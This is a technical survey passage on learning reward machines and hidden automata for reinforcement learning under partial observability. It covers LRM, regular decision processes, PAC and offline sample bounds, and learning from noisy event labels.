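Some tasks need many states only because they involve many similar objects. Ardon and colleagues give the example of visiting all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. An ordinary machine must track which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited, so it needs six states for two of them and 2¹⁰ + 2 = 1,026 for ten. It also needs a separate edge for every blue checkpoint.

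Their first-order reward machine, FORM, has four states however many checkpoints there are. Its edges carry the conditions "for all X, yellow(X)", "there is an X with blue(X)" and "goal". The labels must therefore identify each object and its properties, for example blue(o₄) for checkpoint 4. A buffer stores every label seen since the machine entered its current state. The "for all" condition holds once the buffer includes every yellow checkpoint, while the "there is" condition depends only on the latest label. The machine empties the buffer whenever it changes state, so a blue checkpoint visited too early does not count.

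FORM learned machines for tasks on which the earlier methods failed, and it transferred better to new tasks. A machine that refers only to "yellow" still works when the number of yellow checkpoints changes. However, the buffer now stores part of the memory that the machine's states used to hold, so an agent that knows only its position and the machine state cannot tell which yellow checkpoints are left. Ardon and colleagues have several agents learn policies for the shared machine together, and attribute part of the gain in learning speed and transfer to this joint learning.

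## Reward machines as memory when the agent cannot see everything (LRM)

JIRP failed on the taxi task because it adds states only to explain rewards, while the agent needed to remember whether the passenger was in the car. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) presents LRM (learned reward machines), a method for tasks that require such memory. LRM searches for a machine that helps predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent uses the machine's state as its memory. An extended version, *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), improves the search and appeared in a journal in 2023.

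An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations do not reveal the full state. The usual model, a partially observable Markov decision process, adds a set O of observations and a probability ω(o | s) of observing o in state s. Rewards and transitions still depend only on the current state and action, but the agent does not see the state, so its best action can depend on everything it has observed and done so far.

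Someone who knew all the probabilities could summarise this history as a belief state b, which gives the probability b(s) of being in each state s. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o′ | s′) · Σ over s of p(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where ∝ means that the values must still be scaled to add up to 1. A policy that is optimal given the belief state is optimal for the environment. A reinforcement learning agent knows neither p nor ω, so it can't calculate b. In LRM, the state of the learned machine takes its place.

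### The cookie world

The running example has an orange, a green and a blue room, connected by a hallway. When the agent presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the green or the blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches and eats the cookie, and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. The agent sees only the room it is in. The event vocabulary has an event for each room, for the hallway, and for seeing a cookie, pressing the button and eating a cookie.

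Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three reward machines for this task. All three output 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise, so no trace of labels and rewards can distinguish them.

The "naive" machine has a single state, so it can't record anything about the past. JIRP would return it because it is the smallest consistent machine. With this machine, an agent in the hallway can't tell whether there is a cookie or which room it has already checked.

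The "optimal" machine has three states, each with a simple policy. In u₀ the agent goes to press the button. In u₁ it goes to the blue room and eats the cookie if there is one. If the room is empty, the machine moves to u₂, where the agent goes to the green room. Together, these policies are optimal for the whole task. But a learner searching for such a machine directly would have to work out the best policy for every candidate, which Toro Icarte and colleagues consider too much computation.

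The "perfect" machine has four states, which record everything the agent can know about the cookie:

| State | What the agent knows |
|---|---|
| u₀ | There is no cookie |
| u₁ | There is a cookie in the green or the blue room |
| u₂ | The cookie is in the green room |
| u₃ | The cookie is in the blue room |

These states match the belief states. After the agent presses the button, the cookie has probability 1/2 of being in each room. If the agent then finds the blue room empty, the formula multiplies the probability for blue by 0 and the probability for green by 1, so the cookie is certainly in the green room. The perfect machine represents this update by moving from u₁ to u₂.

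### What makes a machine perfect

Formally, a reward machine is perfect for an environment and a labelling function if every trace that any policy can generate satisfies

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

where xₜ is the machine's state at step t. Once the agent knows the current observation and the machine state, the rest of the history cannot improve its prediction of the next observation or reward. The pair ⟨o, x⟩ then behaves like the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. It follows that the best policy over these pairs is also the best policy for the original environment, however much of the history other policies might use.

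Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. Their proof gives the machine one state for each belief state. The 2019 version adds that the machine is perfect for "some labelling function", which matters because the proof uses a separate event for every combination of action and observation. A vocabulary chosen by a person may lack events that a perfect machine needs. For example, if the cookie world had no event for pressing the button, no machine could record that a cookie had appeared until the agent saw it.

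The number of belief states can easily be infinite. Suppose the agent had a sensor in the hallway that indicated the cookie's room correctly 80% of the time. If the sensor had indicated green n more times than blue, the odds in favour of green would be 4ⁿ to 1. Each value of n would give a different probability for the next reading, so no finite machine would be perfect.

L\* can recover the four-state machine if that machine is the true reward function. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, tested this in a slightly modified cookie world, and L\* learned the machine correctly in all ten trials, in about a second each. The test does not cover LRM's problem, in which the rewards alone give the learner no reason to add the other three states.

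### Scoring a machine by what it rules out

To find a perfect machine, LRM predicts only which labels are possible, not how likely they are. The more obvious method is to fit a model of Pr(o′, r | o, x, a) for each candidate machine and keep the one that predicts best, but this takes a lot of computation, especially if the observations are images.

To score a machine, LRM runs it over the stored traces. For every machine state x and label ℓ, it collects the set N(x, ℓ) of labels that came immediately after ℓ while the machine was in x. It then adds up the logarithms of the sizes of these sets over all steps t of all traces i and looks for the machine with the lowest total:

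minimise Σ over i and t of log |N(xᵢₜ, ℓᵢₜ)|

A set with one label adds nothing to the total, because log 1 = 0, and a larger set adds more because the machine rules out fewer labels. The logarithm comes from treating all labels in a set as equally likely. Each label then has probability 1/|N|, so a low total means that the traces have a high probability.

Take one short trace from the cookie world. LRM usually deletes immediate repetitions of a label first, as ISA does, which leaves:

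hallway, orange, button, orange, hallway, blue, hallway, green with cookie, eaten, green, hallway

The one-state machine puts all visits to the hallway together:

| Label | Times followed by another label | Labels seen next | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 3 | orange, blue, green with cookie | 3 × log 3 = 3.30 |
| orange | 2 | button, hallway | 2 × log 2 = 1.39 |
| the other five | 1 each | one each | 0 |

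The total is 4.68. The perfect machine is in u₀ for the first visit to the hallway, u₁ for the second and u₂ for the third, and each visit has its own set with a single label. It is also in different states before and after the agent presses the button, so the two visits to the orange room no longer share a set. Its total is 0.

This trace is too short to give a fair score, because the agent chooses at random where to go from the hallway, and no machine can predict that choice. With plenty of random exploration, the one-state machine's set for the hallway grows to five labels: orange, green with or without a cookie, and blue with or without a cookie. The perfect machine has the same five in u₁ but only three in each of the other states. In u₂, for example, the next label can be orange, blue without a cookie, or green with one. A visit to the hallway in these states adds log 3 = 1.10 to the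 score instead of log 5 = 1.61. The three-state machine loses some of this advantage because it has no state for a cookie that the agent saw and left in the blue room.

The score does not penalise extra states, so LRM needs a limit on their number. With little data, it uses spare states to memorise the traces. In the cookie world, an exact solver reached a score of 12.6 on 1,000 steps with at most five states, and 6.5 with at most ten. On a million steps, the best average scores were 26,462.6 and 26,461.7, so raising the limit barely improved the score.

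A further theorem is meant to show that every perfect machine within the state limit has the lowest possible score if the data are unlimited and come from a policy that keeps trying every action. One conference reviewer of *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* could not follow the last step of the proof and suspected a discrepancy between the definition of a perfect machine and the score.

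The suspicion is justified, because a perfect machine may rely on the agent's current observation, which includes its position, while the score uses only the label. Suppose the doors are several cells apart and LRM keeps repeated labels. When the agent has just stepped out of the orange room, its next label can only be hallway or orange. A machine with an extra state for this moment has two labels in its set, while the four-state machine in u₀ has four (hallway, orange, green and blue). The larger machine therefore gets a better score, although its extra state adds no information beyond the agent's position. Deleting repeated labels removes this particular counterexample, because the next room can then be any of the three.

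### Searching for a machine

LRM's original search method is tabu search. It starts from a random machine and examines all its neighbours, which are the machines that differ from it in one transition. With ten states and ten labels, there are 100 transitions with nine alternatives each, so a machine has about 900 neighbours. The search moves to the neighbour with the best score, even if that score is worse than the current one. It adds each machine it leaves to a "tabu" list and may not revisit machines on the list, which prevents it from going back and forth between the same few machines. After 100 moves, it returns the best machine it has found.

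Scoring the neighbours takes most of the time. With a million steps of experience and 62 parallel workers, a simple Python program took less than 2.5 minutes in each of the three test environments, or up to about two and a half hours of computation per environment across all workers. Deleting repetitions helps a great deal, and in the cookie world it shortened a million steps to about 49,000 labels. The learner must then require that if a label leads into a state, the same label keeps the machine there. Otherwise the machine could change state again while the agent was just walking along the hallway. As with ISA, deleting repetitions means the machine can no longer count them.

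In the 2021 version, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared tabu search with two exact methods, integer programming and constraint programming, and with a simpler local search that restarts from a new random machine whenever no neighbour is better. Each method had ten minutes on each of 120 problems. The exact methods did well on small data sets, but the local search with restarts found the best machine, or tied for it, on 85 problems, compared with 60 for constraint programming, 38 for integer programming and 28 for tabu search.

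The 2019 version also compares the learned machines with hand-written perfect ones. Most learned machines scored at least as well on the traces used for learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that the search found perfect machines in most runs, but an equal score doesn't prove this, as the gravity example below shows. A better score may only mean that the traces were missing some labels that the perfect machine correctly allows.

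### Acting and relearning

The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps, and LRM learns a machine from these traces. The agent then learns a policy over pairs of observation and machine state. If the agent sees a label outside the current set N(x, ℓ), LRM adds the trace to its data and searches for a new machine. LRM adopts the new machine only if it scores lower than the old one, in which case the agent relearns its policy from scratch.

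A counterexample in LRM is an unexpected label, whereas in JIRP it is an unexpected reward. Unexpected labels reveal only machines that rule out too much. The one-state machine rules out too little, but after enough exploration its sets contain every label that can occur, so no label will contradict it. LRM therefore has to find a machine with enough memory in its first search, or in a later search triggered by something else in the traces.

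LRM chooses the machine without using rewards, then fills in the output function with the average reward for each pair of machine state and label. QRM needs this function for its extra updates.

Those updates also need a correction, because they assume that the machine state is unrelated to what happens next. In the cookie world, the machine state carries information about where the cookie is. An agent that enters the green room and sees a cookie should not use this experience to update u₀, in which no cookie exists, or u₃, in which the cookie is in the blue room. LRM therefore updates a machine state only if the label that occurred is in that state's set. This excludes experiences that are impossible in a state, but not those that are much less likely in that state than in another.

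### Three experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LRM in three environments with the same layout of rooms and a 5% chance that an action fails. The first is the cookie world, with episodes of 5,000 steps. In the symbol task, a symbol in the orange room, sometimes with an arrow, shows which symbol the agent must reach in another room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one. In the two-keys task, the agent must open two doors to reach a coffee. It can carry only one key at a time, and the keys are either both in the green room, both in the blue room, or split between the two.

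The machines could have up to ten states. One version of LRM learned its policy with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), an improved form of the deep Q-network, and the other with deep QRM, which trains a separate network for each machine state. Three of the four baselines used the policy-learning algorithms A3C, ACER and PPO, each with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The fourth was a DDQN that received the last ten observations. All four baselines also received information on which events were true.

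Across 30 runs in each environment, LRM with the restarting local search reached an optimal policy in the cookie world and came close to one in the symbol task. In the two-keys task, LRM with deep QRM found considerably better policies than LRM with DDQN. The baselines did better than random actions but made little progress in any environment. The comparison favours the baselines, because the graphs show their best run at each point but LRM's median run.

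One conference reviewer called the baselines biased because LRM in effect learns a model of the environment and none of them does. Another asked whether a window of ten observations was enough. The 2021 version states that the agent can walk from any room to any other in fewer than ten steps. That is enough if the agent goes straight from one room to the next, but a detour can push the last useful observation out of the window. All three environments are also small grids whose event vocabulary suits the task.

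To find out why deep QRM did better than DDQN in the two-keys task, the researchers ran each once with the same hand-written seven-state machine. The DDQN agent spent a long time walking into the second door without a key. It used one network for all machine states, and the reward for reaching the coffee probably made that room look valuable even when the door was closed. After a million training steps, both agents solved the task, DDQN in 102 steps and deep QRM in 83.

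### The gravity example

Toro Icarte and colleagues built a small environment in which LRM can fail to find the reward machine it needs. The agent earns a reward for eating a cookie above it, but an invisible force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up. A button turns the force off or back on. The best policy is to press the button and then eat the cookie. The vocabulary contains only "button pressed" and "cookie eaten".

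The perfect machine has two states, one for when the force is on and one for when it is off, and each button press switches between them. Without this machine, the agent cannot determine whether to press the button or start climbing.

LRM's score does not favor this machine over one with a single state. The agent occasionally manages to move up even with the force on, so it can reach the cookie whether the force is on or off. In either case, the label after a blank one can be blank, button or cookie. Both machines therefore have a set of three possible next labels and incur a penalty of log 3. The button makes the cookie far easier to reach, but the score doesn't reflect this because it counts a label that follows once in a thousand steps the same as one that follows every second step.

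More data can make matters worse. If the agent has never reached the cookie against the force, the two-state machine's set for that case contains only two labels, so the machine gets the better score. A single lucky climb adds the third label and removes the advantage. A score based on how often each label follows would still detect a difference, but it would require estimating probabilities for every candidate. The correction to QRM also fails here because every label is possible in both states, so the agent would use its failed climbs with the force on to update the values for when the force is off.

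### A separate machine for transitions

Wu and colleagues do without LRM's score by dividing the agent's memory between a reward machine and a transition machine. In their locked-room task, LRM would need a single machine that records both the key and the visit to the toilet, so it can't simply look for the smallest machine. With two machines, each can be the smallest that fits its own data.

Like a reward machine, the transition machine changes state with the labels. It predicts the next observation from its state, the current observation and the action. When the agent observes "corridor" and moves up, the machine predicts "corridor" if the agent does not yet have the key and "locked room" if it does. The agent then learns a policy over triples of observation, reward machine state and transition machine state.

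One algorithm, DB-RPNI, learns both machines by adapting the state merging of RPNI. At every state of the initial tree, it records what followed each observation-action pair, which is the next observation for the transition machine and the reward for the reward machine. It merges two states unless they, or any states that would have to merge as a result, have different records for the same pair.

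A history with the key and one without it have different records for "corridor, move up", so the transition machine puts them in different states. The reward for this move is 0 in both cases, so the reward machine can merge them. DB-RPNI learns the transition machine first and adds its state to the observations before it learns the reward machine. Otherwise the reward machine may end up with extra states for effects that belong to the environment. For example, if entering the locked room earned a reward, "corridor, move up" would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and the reward machine would also need states to track the key.

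DB-RPNI also deletes labels that the user knows to have no effect, such as blank ones. On 10,000 traces from a 25 × 25 grid, learning both machines took about 70 minutes with this step and 18 hours without it. Ordinary Q-learning with the two machines converged to an optimal policy on that grid.

Wu and colleagues report that DB-RPNI is up to three orders of magnitude faster than two earlier methods. One, by Abate and colleagues, fits a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences with unobserved states. The other, the integer programming method of Hyde and Santos (2024) in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, needs no event vocabulary because it learns the triggers for state changes from the data. The hidden Markov model method was the slower of the two. It took 104 seconds on the 3 × 3 grid and over 6,000 seconds on the 4 × 4 grid, and it timed out on the 5 × 5 grid. DB-RPNI was more than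 1,500 times as fast on the 4 × 4 grid. Wu and colleagues did not compare DB-RPNI with LRM because, they say, the speed and quality of a local search depend on its settings.

LRM's own environments would not allow such a comparison, because DB-RPNI requires every action to have a fixed result. In the cookie world, the agent may press the button and walk to the green room in two traces but find a cookie in only one. The labels up to the door are identical, so both results belong to the same tree state and the same observation-action pair, and a transition machine can output only one of them. The 5% chance that an action fails causes the same problem. Wu and colleagues suggest using probabilistic automata to extend the method to random environments, and regular decision processes already combine a finite automaton with transition probabilities that depend on its state.

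## Guarantees when the world's dynamics also depend on history (regular decision processes)

A regular decision process is an environment in which the next observation and the reward both depend on the history, but only through the state of a finite automaton that the agent cannot see. Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced the model in 2019. History affects only the reward in a reward machine, but here it can also affect what happens next, as when a door opens only for an agent that asked for permission earlier.

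If a history leads the automaton to state q, then for every action a, observation o and reward r,

Pr(o, r | history, a) = Pr(o, r | q, a)

and the automaton moves on to state τ(q, a, o). Because τ is a fixed function, an agent that knew the automaton could work out q from its own history, treat q as an ordinary Markov state and solve the task with standard methods. The state of a perfect reward machine serves much the same purpose. But this automaton reads raw actions and observations, so nobody has to supply an event vocabulary or a labelling function, as long as the set of observations is finite.

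### A signal at the start of a corridor

*Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the T-maze, a task Bram Bakker devised in 2001. The agent starts at one end of a corridor. The other end branches north and south, and one branch holds the goal. The agent's first observation is 011 if the goal is to the north and 110 if it is to the south. In the corridor it observes 101 or 111 with equal probability, and at the junction it observes 010, wherever the goal is.

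The agent has to remember the first observation until it reaches the junction. A window of the last ten observations fails if the corridor is longer than that. An automaton needs only two copies of the maze, one for each signal, although Deb and colleagues also give each state a step counter because their episodes have a fixed length.

### What a PAC guarantee adds to convergence

JIRP's theorem guarantees an optimal policy only in the limit, with no bound on the number of episodes. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee includes such a bound. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and some parameters of the environment. The bound grows slowly as δ shrinks, since going from 99% to 99.99% confidence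 only doubles ln(1/δ).

*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gave the first such guarantee for these environments. The agent produces a sequence of policies, and the theorem bounds the time until all later policies are good. But the bound depends on properties of the hidden automaton, so the agent can't tell when it has reached that point.

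### Testing, merging and solving

If the user can give an upper limit n on the number of automaton states, the method works as follows:

1. The agent explores by choosing actions uniformly at random. Before each action, it ends the episode with probability 1/(10n + 1). For n = 20, an episode has 200 actions on average.
2. The agent treats each combination of action, observation and reward as a single symbol, so an episode becomes a string. With a fixed way of exploring, the environment generates these strings exactly as a probabilistic automaton would. Each state has a probability for every next symbol, and the symbol determines the next state.
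3. An algorithm called AdaCT builds this automaton outwards from the initial state. For each symbol that can follow a confirmed state, it creates a candidate state and collects the futures that the agent recorded from there. If these futures differ significantly from those of every confirmed state, the candidate becomes a new state. Otherwise AdaCT merges it with a state it resembles.
4. The agent removes the effect of its random exploration from the probabilities, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process over the automaton's states, and solves it.
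5. To act, the agent runs the automaton on its history and looks up the best action for the resulting state.

In the T-maze, the history 011, 101 and the history 011, 111 have the same distribution of futures, so they belong in the same state. The histories 011 and 110 have different futures because a different turn earns the reward after each.

RPNI also merges states, but it can reject a merge after a single contradictory reward. When outcomes are random, two visits to the same state can have different futures by chance, so AdaCT has to compare frequencies. With too little data to detect a difference, it merges states that should stay separate.

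### The sample bound

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected number of actions is at most

(|A| · n · |Σ|) / (ρ · η) · [ 1/μ² + n² · |Σ|² · |A|² · R² / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²) ]

where |A| is the number of actions, |Σ| is the number of possible symbols, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. Three parameters describe how hard the environment is to explore:

- Reachability, ρ, is the lowest probability with which random actions reach any given state that they can reach at all, within as many steps as there are states.
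- The degree of determinism, η, is the probability of the rarest possible observation after any history and action. A small η means that the agent will seldom see some transition.
- Distinguishability, μ, measures how different the futures of two states must be. For each pair of states, take the single future whose probability differs most between them. μ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

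Ronca and De Giacomo's example is a grid of two rows in which an enemy guards each column. The agent picks a row at every step and earns a reward of 1 if the enemy is in the other row. The enemy is in the top row with probability p₀ or p₁, and the probability switches from one to the other every time the agent hits an enemy. With five columns, the automaton has ten states, one for each combination of column and probability. If p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.5, then ρ = 0.5, η = 0.4 and μ = 0.05.

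With these numbers, the term for telling states apart is 800,000 actions. The other term, for estimating the probabilities accurately enough to plan with, is about 3 × 10¹⁶ for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The theorem proves that the effort grows polynomially, but it gives little idea of how many steps a real run would take.

If the agent isn't given a limit on the number of states, it tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, collecting new data each time. The bound then contains 1/μ¹⁰ instead of 1/μ².

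Distinguishability matters because the state is hidden. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024), by contrast, the agent observes the reward machine's state and has to learn only how the state and the observations change. The paper bounds regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start.

### How distinguishability becomes exponentially small

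Suppose an agent in the T-maze always walks east and then turns north or south at random, and ten corridor observations lie ahead of it. If the signal was for north, each future that ends with a rewarded turn north has probability (1/2)¹⁰ · 1/2 = 1/2,048. If the signal was for south, that future has probability 0. No single future's probability differs by more between the two signals, so μ is at most 1/2,048 and 1/μ² is about 4.2 million. Each additional corridor cell multiplies 1/μ² by four.

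The bound is polynomial in 1/μ, but 1/μ can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the enemy grid, though, the next observation distinguishes the two settings, so μ stays at 0.05 however many columns there are.

The difficulty in the T-maze comes from comparing futures one at a time, but some environments are hard for any method. Ronca and De Giacomo prove that, under the standard cryptographic assumption that noisy parity is hard to learn, no algorithm can achieve a polynomial bound without μ. In their construction, the agent observes a series of random bits and then earns a reward for guessing whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. The next observation gives the answer but is sometimes wrong. An automaton for this task needs about two states per bit. Since m bits have only 2^m possible subsets, a number of episodes roughly proportional to m contains enough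 information to identify the right one, but no known algorithm can do so from that many episodes in polynomial time.

### Exploring with a half-built automaton

Random exploration rarely gets far in a long task, so Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent use the automaton while it is still incomplete. A Markov abstraction is a function that maps histories to a finite set of states and preserves the probabilities of what happens next. In the part of the automaton that the learner has confirmed, the agent runs R-max, which favours unfamiliar actions. When the agent reaches a candidate state, it acts at random until the episode ends, and the learner uses what follows to test that candidate. Either the confirmed part is enough for a near-optimal policy, or R-max keeps reaching candidates until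 the learner can confirm one as a new state or merge it with a confirmed one.

The researchers averaged their results over five training runs. In a slot machine task where every unrewarded pull sends the agent back to the start, the method clearly did better than random exploration. In the enemy grid, it worked with up to 64 columns. In an 8 × 8 grid where the agent's position is missing from a fifth of its observations, it reached optimal behaviour after about 500,000 episodes of at most 15 steps.

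It did poorly on four tasks from earlier work by Abadi and Brafman. It did not converge on the larger versions of a maze that rotates the agent's orientation every few actions. It needed very many episodes on the other tasks, and Ronca and colleagues blame low distinguishability.

They also compared their method with LRM, and each method failed to converge on the other's tasks. They suggest that LRM may have failed because of its local search, and attribute their own method's failure to the low distinguishability of the cookie world and the other LRM environments. Low distinguishability can't be the whole explanation, because their method also beat LRM on Abadi and Brafman's tasks, where distinguishability is low too. The PAC guarantee did not make their method reliably better in practice than LRM, which has no such guarantee.

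### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of episodes, recorded under a behaviour policy, and cannot collect more. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for this setting called RegORL. It learns an automaton from half of the episodes, layer by layer from the first step to the last. In the other half, it replaces every observation with the automaton's state. The result looks like data from an ordinary Markov decision process, so any offline algorithm for such processes can learn a policy from it.

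The data must cover what a good policy would do. Cipollone and colleagues measure this with a concentrability coefficient:

C\* = max over t, q, a, o of d\*(q, a, o) / d_b(q, a, o)

where d\* and d_b are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the behaviour policy produce this combination of state, action and observation at step t. In the T-maze, an agent that always walks east and turns at random gives C\* = 2, because it makes the right turn half of the time. If it chose among all four directions at random, it would walk ten cells east and turn correctly without a wasted step only once in 4¹¹ attempts, which makes C\* about 4.2 million.

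For automaton learning, the original bound on the number of episodes was proportional to √H/(d · μ), where H is the episode length and d is the probability of the rarest combination that the behaviour policy produces. Deb and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof and added a factor of √H/μ, so the corrected bound is proportional to H/(d · μ²). For the T-maze with ten corridor cells, the correction raises the bound about 7,000-fold.

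Cipollone and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of H/μ₁ + C\* · H²/ε² episodes. μ₁ adds up the differences over all futures instead of taking the largest one, so it does not shrink as the T-maze gets longer. This lower bound left open whether a better test could avoid needing exponentially many episodes. The main paper has no experiments.

### Comparing groups of futures

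Deb and colleagues provide such a test in a paper first released as *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) and published in its final version in 2025. The test compares the probabilities of groups of futures, each defined by a simple pattern such as "at some point, a move north earns a reward". In the T-maze, half of the futures match this pattern after the signal for north and none do after the signal for south, so the difference is 1/2 however long the corridor is.

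The effect on the amount of data is large. RegORL treats two states as distinct if the largest difference it measures is at least

√( 2 · ln(8 · s^ℓ / δ) / m )

where s is the number of combinations of action, observation and reward, ℓ is the number of steps left, and m is the number of recorded futures for the state that has fewer. With 40 combinations, 11 steps left and δ = 0.01, m must be about 400 million before a difference of 1/2,048 reaches this threshold. In the new test, 2 · P takes the place of 8 · s^ℓ, where P is the number of patterns. There are 49 patterns that specify one or two of the action, observation and reward at a single step. A difference of 1/2 then reaches the threshold with 74 recorded futures.

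The user has to choose the patterns in advance. Single-step patterns ignore order, so they cannot distinguish two states that differ only in whether a key comes before or after a door. Longer patterns can, but their number grows exponentially with the number of steps they specify. If no pattern distinguishes two states, the learner merges them however much data it has. The noisy parity result still applies to this method, because no short pattern reveals the parity of many bits.

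In their experiments, Deb and colleagues used patterns about single steps. They compared this approach with a version that still examines individual futures but stores the counts in a compact table, and with FlexFringe, an existing program for learning probabilistic automata. The results table gives the average reward, with the time taken to learn the automaton in brackets. The maximum reward is 4 in the T-maze and 1 elsewhere.

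| Task | Episode length | FlexFringe | Individual futures | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy grid | 5 | 1.0 (0.03 s) | 1.0 (0.3 s) | 1.0 (0.01 s) |
| T-maze | 5 | 0 (0.11 s) | 4.0 (10.1 s) | 4.0 (0.26 s) |
| Cookie world | 9 | 1.0 (0.36 s) | 1.0 (6.05 s) | 1.0 (0.08 s) |
| Cheese maze | 6 | 0.69 (19.3 s) | 0.40 (207 s) | 0.87 (12.1 s) |
| Mini-hall | 15 | 0.33 (25.8 s) | over 1,800 s | 0.86 (29.9 s) |

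Using patterns gave the best reward, or tied for it, on every task. As the researchers lengthened the T-maze's corridor, learning time grew linearly when they used patterns and exponentially when they used individual futures. They ran the pattern version on corridors of up to 100 cells.

The automata are much larger than reward machines for similar tasks. For the cookie world, the automaton has 91 states and the perfect reward machine has four. The automaton needs more because it must also track the agent's location and the number of steps left. In Mini-hall, the pattern version produced 6,098 states, compared with 897 for FlexFringe. Except in the corridor test, episodes had at most 15 steps, while LRM's cookie world used episodes of 5,000 steps.

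### Which assumptions a practitioner could check

If episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many observations, some finite automaton always fits, because it can have a separate state for every history. RegORL assumes this worst case when the user gives no limit on the number of states. The important question is whether a small automaton fits, and nobody can confirm that before learning one.

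Coverage can be partly checked. If the behaviour policy is known and gives every action a probability of at least p at every step, then C\* is at most (1/p)^H. This bound is finite but usually far too large to be useful. The exact value of C\* depends on the hidden states and the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find.

Visiting every state does not guarantee that an agent can distinguish two models. Murjani and Patel (2026) show this in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* with a small T-maze where the agent can wait or run. In one model, running reveals a cue from the start of the episode, while in the other it gives a random result. Waiting gives a random result in both. An agent that always waits visits both memory states of the first model, each with probability 1/2, but its data can never favour either model.

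Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, determines whether any amount of data from a known behaviour policy could distinguish two given models. It runs the two automata side by side and searches for a reachable pair of states in which some action the policy takes has different outcome probabilities. If there is no such pair, more data from the same policy will not help. Running the search with other actions allowed then finds the shortest experiment that would distinguish the models. PEC agreed with a brute-force check on 3,700 pairs of models and searched about a million pairs of states in 4.65 seconds.

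Murjani and Patel calculated RegORL's distinguishability parameter for four small environments and found that it was zero in three. In the fourth, RegORL's assumption held only because the policy reached a single state at each step, so there were no two states to compare. These results are not an estimate of how often real datasets fail, because in all four cases the behaviour policy could not separate the two models.

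The suggested experiments help most when the informative sequence of actions is long. In the four small environments, they were no better than random exploration. In a corridor where the agent had to take seven steps and then test something, five episodes of the suggested experiment typically gave odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true model, while five random episodes gave about 1.1 to 1.

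PEC requires someone to write down both models first. If it works with estimated probabilities, it also needs a tolerance for sampling error, and the right tolerance depends on how far apart the models are. Whether a dataset identifies a unique automaton of a given size remains an open problem.

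## Learning from unreliable event detectors (Prob-IRM)

JIRP, ISA and LRM treat every label as correct, but real event detectors sometimes miss an event or report one that did not happen. A learner that must fit every trace exactly has to encode such errors as part of the task.

Suppose the agent fetches coffee and delivers it, but the coffee sensor misses the cup. The trace is then {}, {}, {}, {}, {o} with a final reward of 1. In an earlier trace, the agent walked straight to the office, which gave {}, {}, {o} with a reward of 0. JIRP can still fit both traces along with a correctly labelled delivery, but its machine needs three states instead of two and has to count blank labels, so that entering the office earns a reward after four blanks but not after two. ISA deletes blank labels first, which leaves only o in both traces. An automaton would have to both accept and not accept this sequence,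 so no automaton of any size fits.

A sensor that always makes the same mistake can do as much harm. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid with two rows of five cells. Coffee is in the second cell of the top row, the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row, and obstacles are in the second and third cells of the bottom row. The agent earns 1 for delivering coffee without touching an obstacle. Suppose the sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row. An agent that walks along the top row to this cell and then steps down into the office produces the labels {}, {c}, {}, {obstacle}, {o} and earns 1. An agent that steps down one cell earlier, onto a real obstacle, and then moves right into the office produces the same labels but earns 0, so no reward machine can reproduce both rewards.

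Some sensor errors do not affect the reward, such as mistaking water for coffee when the task accepts either.

Prob-IRM (probabilistic induction of reward machines) lets the learner leave some traces unexplained. Like ISA, it uses ILASP to search for machines. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) introduced Prob-IRM in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, and in October 2026 Parać and colleagues extended it to neural network policies and continuous environments.

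### From sensor readings to probabilities

Prob-IRM replaces the labelling function with a noisy labelling function, which gives a probability for every event at every step. Calculating these probabilities requires the prior probability of each event and the sensitivity and specificity of each sensor. Sensitivity is the chance that the sensor reports an event that occurred, and specificity is the chance that it does not report an event that did not occur.

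In one example, the grid has 108 cells, two of them with coffee, and the coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a report of coffee is true:

(0.99 · 2/108) / (0.99 · 2/108 + 0.01 · 106/108) ≈ 0.65

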